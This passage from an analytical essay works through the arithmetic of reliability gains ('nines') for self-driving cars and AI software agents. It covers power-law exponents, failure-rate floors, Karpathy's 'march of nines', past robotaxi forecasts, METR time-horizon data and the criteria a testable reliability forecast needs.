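Suppose the failure rate is proportional to X^(−α), and the input X grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years the input has grown by a factor of 10^(gt), so the failure rate has fallen by a factor of 10^(αgt). One nine is a factor of ten, which takes until αgt = 1:

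years per nine = 1/(αg)

If the input grows fivefold a year, g is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. Waymo's total driverless mileage in four cities grew more slowly, rising 54% in the first half of 2026, or about 2.4-fold a year (g = 0.37). Driverless miles are only a stand-in for training data, but they give some idea of how fast a large fleet gains experience.

| Exponent α | Years per nine, input growing fivefold a year | Years per nine, input growing 2.4-fold a year |
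|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.34 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.188 (Li Auto's open-loop error) | 7.6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 27 |

A driving system that has a serious-injury crash every 10,000 miles needs 2.7 more nines of reliability to match human drivers. With fivefold annual growth, that takes about 4 years if the scaling exponent is 1, 11 years if it is 0.34 and 38 years if it is 0.1.

The longer waits also assume data growth that couldn't happen. Li Auto's largest dataset contained about 30,000 hours of driving. With an exponent of 0.34, one more nine would take 26 million hours, which a million customers' cars driving an hour a day would record in less than a month. The same cars would need 17 years to record enough driving with an exponent of 0.188, and about 800,000 years with 0.1. "14 years per nine" is therefore misleading for a system that learns from recorded driving, because the recordings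 would run out long before then.

### Floors and uncertain exponents

A floor makes the wait longer. Write F₀ for today's failure rate, F∞ for the floor and R for the required rate. Then

years = [1/(αg)] × log₁₀[(F₀ − F∞)/(R − F∞)]

As R gets closer to F∞, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Take a system that has 100 failures per million miles, with a floor of 1 per million, an exponent of 0.34 and fivefold growth:

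| Required failures per million miles | Years without a floor | Years with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 1.1 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| 1.01 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 8.4 | Never |

The first nine arrives only two months late, which gives developers almost no warning. After 4.2 years, the system would have 10.9 failures per million miles instead of 10. Detecting that difference would take about 1,000 recorded failures, even if developers knew everything else about the curve.

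Errors in the exponent also shift the forecast date, especially when the exponent is small. With fivefold annual growth, overestimating the exponent by 0.05 makes the forecast nearly five years too early for each nine if the true exponent is 0.1, but less than a month too early if it is 1.

For rare crashes, the uncertainty in the exponent is much larger than 0.05. With 50 crashes before a tenfold increase in training data and 25 after it, the exponent could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.51. For the system that needs 2.7 nines, the wait could then be from 7.5 to 43 years.

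By comparison, misjudging how much data is needed changes the forecast date little while the data grows exponentially. In one of NVIDIA's own tests, a fitted curve predicted about a third of the data that the model needed. If data grows fivefold a year, that error makes the forecast only about eight months too early. But NVIDIA's test extrapolated to at most four times as much data, whereas adding one nine of reliability at an exponent of 0.34 takes 870 times as much.

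### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work, expects steadier progress than these formulas might suggest. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called this progress a "march of nines". He said that a demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the number.

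That would be 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At the same pace, the system that needs 2.7 nines would match human drivers in about 4.5 to 7 years. But Karpathy was giving an impression rather than a measurement, and he didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per drive or per manoeuvre.

Under a power law, each nine takes the same time, 1/(αg), if the input grows exponentially and there is no floor. This matches his account. If Tesla's input grew fivefold a year, his recollection implies an exponent between 0.57 and 0.86. That is well above the 0.188 that Li Auto measured, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Tesla's engineers were also redesigning the software and the nines include the gains from that work.

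If "work" means data, the power law implies that each nine takes more work than the one before. With an exponent of 0.5, each nine requires multiplying the total data by 100, so the last nine takes far more data than all the earlier ones together. Each nine also takes longer than the one before if the fleet stops growing. For example, if a fleet of fixed size has collected data for one year and the exponent is 1, the next nine takes nine more years, and the one after that takes another 90.

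Other kinds of learning curve fit the march of nines better. In Hutter's memorising model, the error eventually falls exponentially if the number of possible situations is finite, so each nine takes the same amount of additional data. With 1,000 situations and a Zipf power of 2, each nine takes about 3.8 million more examples. Karpathy's rule could therefore be literally true in a narrow operating domain.

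Repairing ordinary software can follow the rule too, but finding the bugs takes longer after each fix. In the program that Butler and Finelli examined, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so each nine took fewer than two fixes. But engineers then had to run the program about four times as long to find the next bug. Karpathy's experience covers a period when Tesla's failures were still common enough to find easily, so the constant pace he saw may not last.

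### How forecasts from the 2010s turned out

Self-driving cars have a long record of public forecasts that came with dates:

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, also of Google: his team aims to make sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | 2015 | 2019 | No driverless service was open to the public yet |
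| Ford: cars without a steering wheel or pedals will carry paying passengers in high volume | 2016 | 2021 | Argo AI, the developer that Ford backed, shut down in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla: more than a million robotaxis will be on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla started a small robotaxi service in 2025 |

All four were too optimistic, but by very different amounts. Brin's forecast came true about three years late if a service in one suburb counts, but it still hasn't come true if the service has to be available to most people. Urmson was stating an aim more than a prediction, but his standard was much harder to meet, because a teenager can do without a licence only if driverless cars go everywhere he needs to go.

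Forecasts of fleet size were less accurate than forecasts of the first service. In 2018, Waymo agreed deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but its recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

Karpathy made a similar mistake privately. He told Patel that he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

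If the perfect ride was 30 miles long, then by the rule of three it couldn't rule out a failure every 10 miles. Human drivers average 4.8 million miles between serious-injury crashes, which is 5.7 nines better. At Karpathy's later estimate of 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, closing that gap takes 9 to 14 years, which gives a date between 2023 and 2028.

That forecast is better than most made at the time, but partly by luck. It starts from the worst failure rate consistent with the ride, applies Tesla's pace to Waymo, and treats any mistake as comparable to a serious crash. Still, someone who had counted the nines of reliability in 2014 would have expected to wait about a decade, not two or three years.

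Pessimists have also been wrong. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. Six years later, Google was testing self-driving cars in ordinary traffic. The record is a good reason to distrust dates based on demos, but not a reason to push every forecast further into the future.

People in the industry have since become more cautious about forecasts. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in June 2025 that he avoids predicting when cars will drive anywhere in any conditions. Earlier that year, Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said he didn't know whether robotaxis would do most of America's driving in his lifetime. Karpathy didn't give a date either, but he told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done, and by "done" he meant that cars drive themselves at such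 a scale that people no longer need a licence.

### Are small exponents a wall?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw a much more pessimistic conclusion about scaling alone. With their exponent of 0.1, they calculate that cutting a model's loss from 10^−2 to 10^−6 takes roughly 10^40 times more parameters and data, which they call "a wall". If parameters and data grew fivefold a year, that reduction would take 57 years. No real dataset could grow by a factor of 10^40, so the 57-year figure is meaningless as a forecast, and "wall" is a fair description of the arithmetic.

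The weak point is the exponent, which describes loss rather than failures. With an exponent of 0.34, four nines would take 580 billion times the data, which is still far out of reach, but with an exponent of 1 they would take only 10,000 times. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe scaling as necessary but insufficient, and they don't claim that cars will never be reliable enough.

The main evidence to the contrary comes from Waymo's cars, which have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They achieved this with a finite amount of data, helped by remote staff and limits on where they drive.

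Karpathy doubts that this counts as solving the problem. He told Patel that Waymo has few cars, that they are uneconomical and that people in remote centres help them more than passengers might expect. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight. He admitted that he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Remote help makes the cars less autonomous, but people on the street still benefit from their low injury rate.

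Patel argued in the interview that progress could be faster now, because large pretrained models supply much of the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build from scratch. He suggested that this work was part of the reason self-driving took so long. Using AI in a new field might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much these models supply, because they still make many mistakes. The experiments on vision models partly support both views, since broad training helped with new combinations of familiar things but much less with wholly new ones.

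The arithmetic about walls can be consistent with Waymo's record, because the arithmetic is about a single model trained on more ordinary data, while the record is that of a whole service in chosen cities. A forecast about robotaxis in those cities should start from their road record. That record is a much weaker guide to a privately owned car that has to drive anywhere without remote help, because more of that car's reliability has to come from the model.

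Neither kind of evidence gives a reliable estimate of how many years each additional nine takes. Waymo's record shows how safe its cars are, but not yet how fast they are improving.

### Time horizons of software agents

Software agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as writing and testing a program. They fail often enough for researchers to compare a moderate level of reliability with a higher one. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

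METR's latest update is from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful.

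The older tasks had become too easy for the best models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Even below that level, the uncertainty was large. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

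An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | tdo |
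| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | tdo |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | Ord |

Ord proposed a simple model that predicts a ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, so the horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

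Under this model, agents also gain nines of reliability at a constant pace. Each additional nine requires a tenfold longer horizon, or 3.3 doublings. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, which gives nearly two years per nine. At the more recent pace of about four months per doubling, a nine takes 13 months, and the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon did.

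METR hasn't published a 99% horizon to check this against. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, because those two are very similar. If so, the 99% horizon would grow at about the same rate, but its current length would still be unknown.

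The measured ratios are all below 0.32, so the constant-hazard model is probably too optimistic about high reliability. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of failing can change as a task goes on. The success rate at task length t is exp[−(t/s)^k], where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over the task if k is below 1. Hamilton found k values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

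With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant hazard but 37 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, so any forecast of when agents will reach 99% on day-long tasks starts with a large uncertainty about how good they are today.

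### Failures that repeat

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Agents fail nearly all the hard tasks that are long enough, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average hazard then appears to fall with length, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

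Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, both succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used this approach on METR's data and found no clear evidence for any model that the hazard falls within a task. For the five best models in METR's older data release, the results suggested instead that the hazard rises at least part of the time. That conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer release it also depends on how METR estimated the human times.

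Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help with the mixed tasks but not with the ones that always fail. Similarly, two fleets of self-driving cars can have the same average failure rate even if one makes occasional mistakes anywhere and the other always mishandles one kind of road closure.

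Requiring repeated success shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which agents succeeded on all four of four attempts half the time. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard and equally difficult tasks, it would be four times shorter. One would expect the smaller drop if failures tend to repeat on the same tasks.

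*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that more capable agents don't automatically become more reliable, so researchers should measure reliability separately. It divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (which includes whether an agent can detect when it is likely to fail) and safety. Predictability may matter most for forecasters, because an agent that asks for help when it is likely to fail can be useful long before it reaches very high reliability.

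Progress on benchmarks may also be faster than progress on real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This period is only five months, and a company's mix of tasks can change as its staff hand over harder work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research organisation Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

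METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same measure to other fields, including self-driving, and finds similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A doubling time measured on software tasks is therefore no basis for predicting when cars or robots will be reliable.

### What a usable forecast has to state

Many of the old self-driving forecasts are hard to score because they didn't define success. A usable forecast needs to define which failure it covers, because deaths, injuries, school-bus violations and spoiled napkins occur at very different rates and may become rarer at different speeds. Forecasts about agents need the same definition, since most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes. It recommends judging everything an agent does during a task, because an agent can take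 a dangerous step and still reach a correct final result.

Even for one kind of failure, a system can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in some rare situation. A forecast can account for this by naming a few rare situations and requiring a minimum success rate in each, as well as a low failure rate overall.

The operating domain has to be part of the forecast because companies can change it. A robotaxi company can lower its crash rate by leaving freeways, or raise it by expanding into snow, without any change in the software's ability. Forecasters should therefore specify in advance the roads, weather and speeds, and whether the car may refuse a trip.

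The forecast also needs to limit human backup, because otherwise a company could meet it by hiring more remote staff. For a car, the limit could be on requests for help per 1,000 miles. For a software agent, it could be on the share of tasks a person has to check or finish.

The required failure rate needs a unit of exposure, such as tasks or days. Patel compares a driver who makes a serious mistake about once in seven years with a coding agent held to the same standard. The agent works so much faster than a person that it could do seven years' worth of work in far less time. A failure rate that is very low per task could therefore still mean frequent failures per day. A forecast of human-level safety should also specify which human rate it uses, since human crash rates vary by place and change over time.

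Finally, the forecaster has to specify what evidence would show that the system has met the standard, and who will publish it. A complete forecast might read: "By the end of 2030, cars with nobody on board will have fewer than 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on all public roads in Arizona, in any weather, with at most one request for remote help per 1,000 miles. An independent body will confirm this from published crash and mileage records, at 95% confidence."

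A system becomes reliable enough before anyone can confirm it. Meeting the example above would take at least 273 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's whole fleet would need about 18 months to drive that far at its early 2026 pace, so the cars would have to reach the required rate by the middle of 2029.
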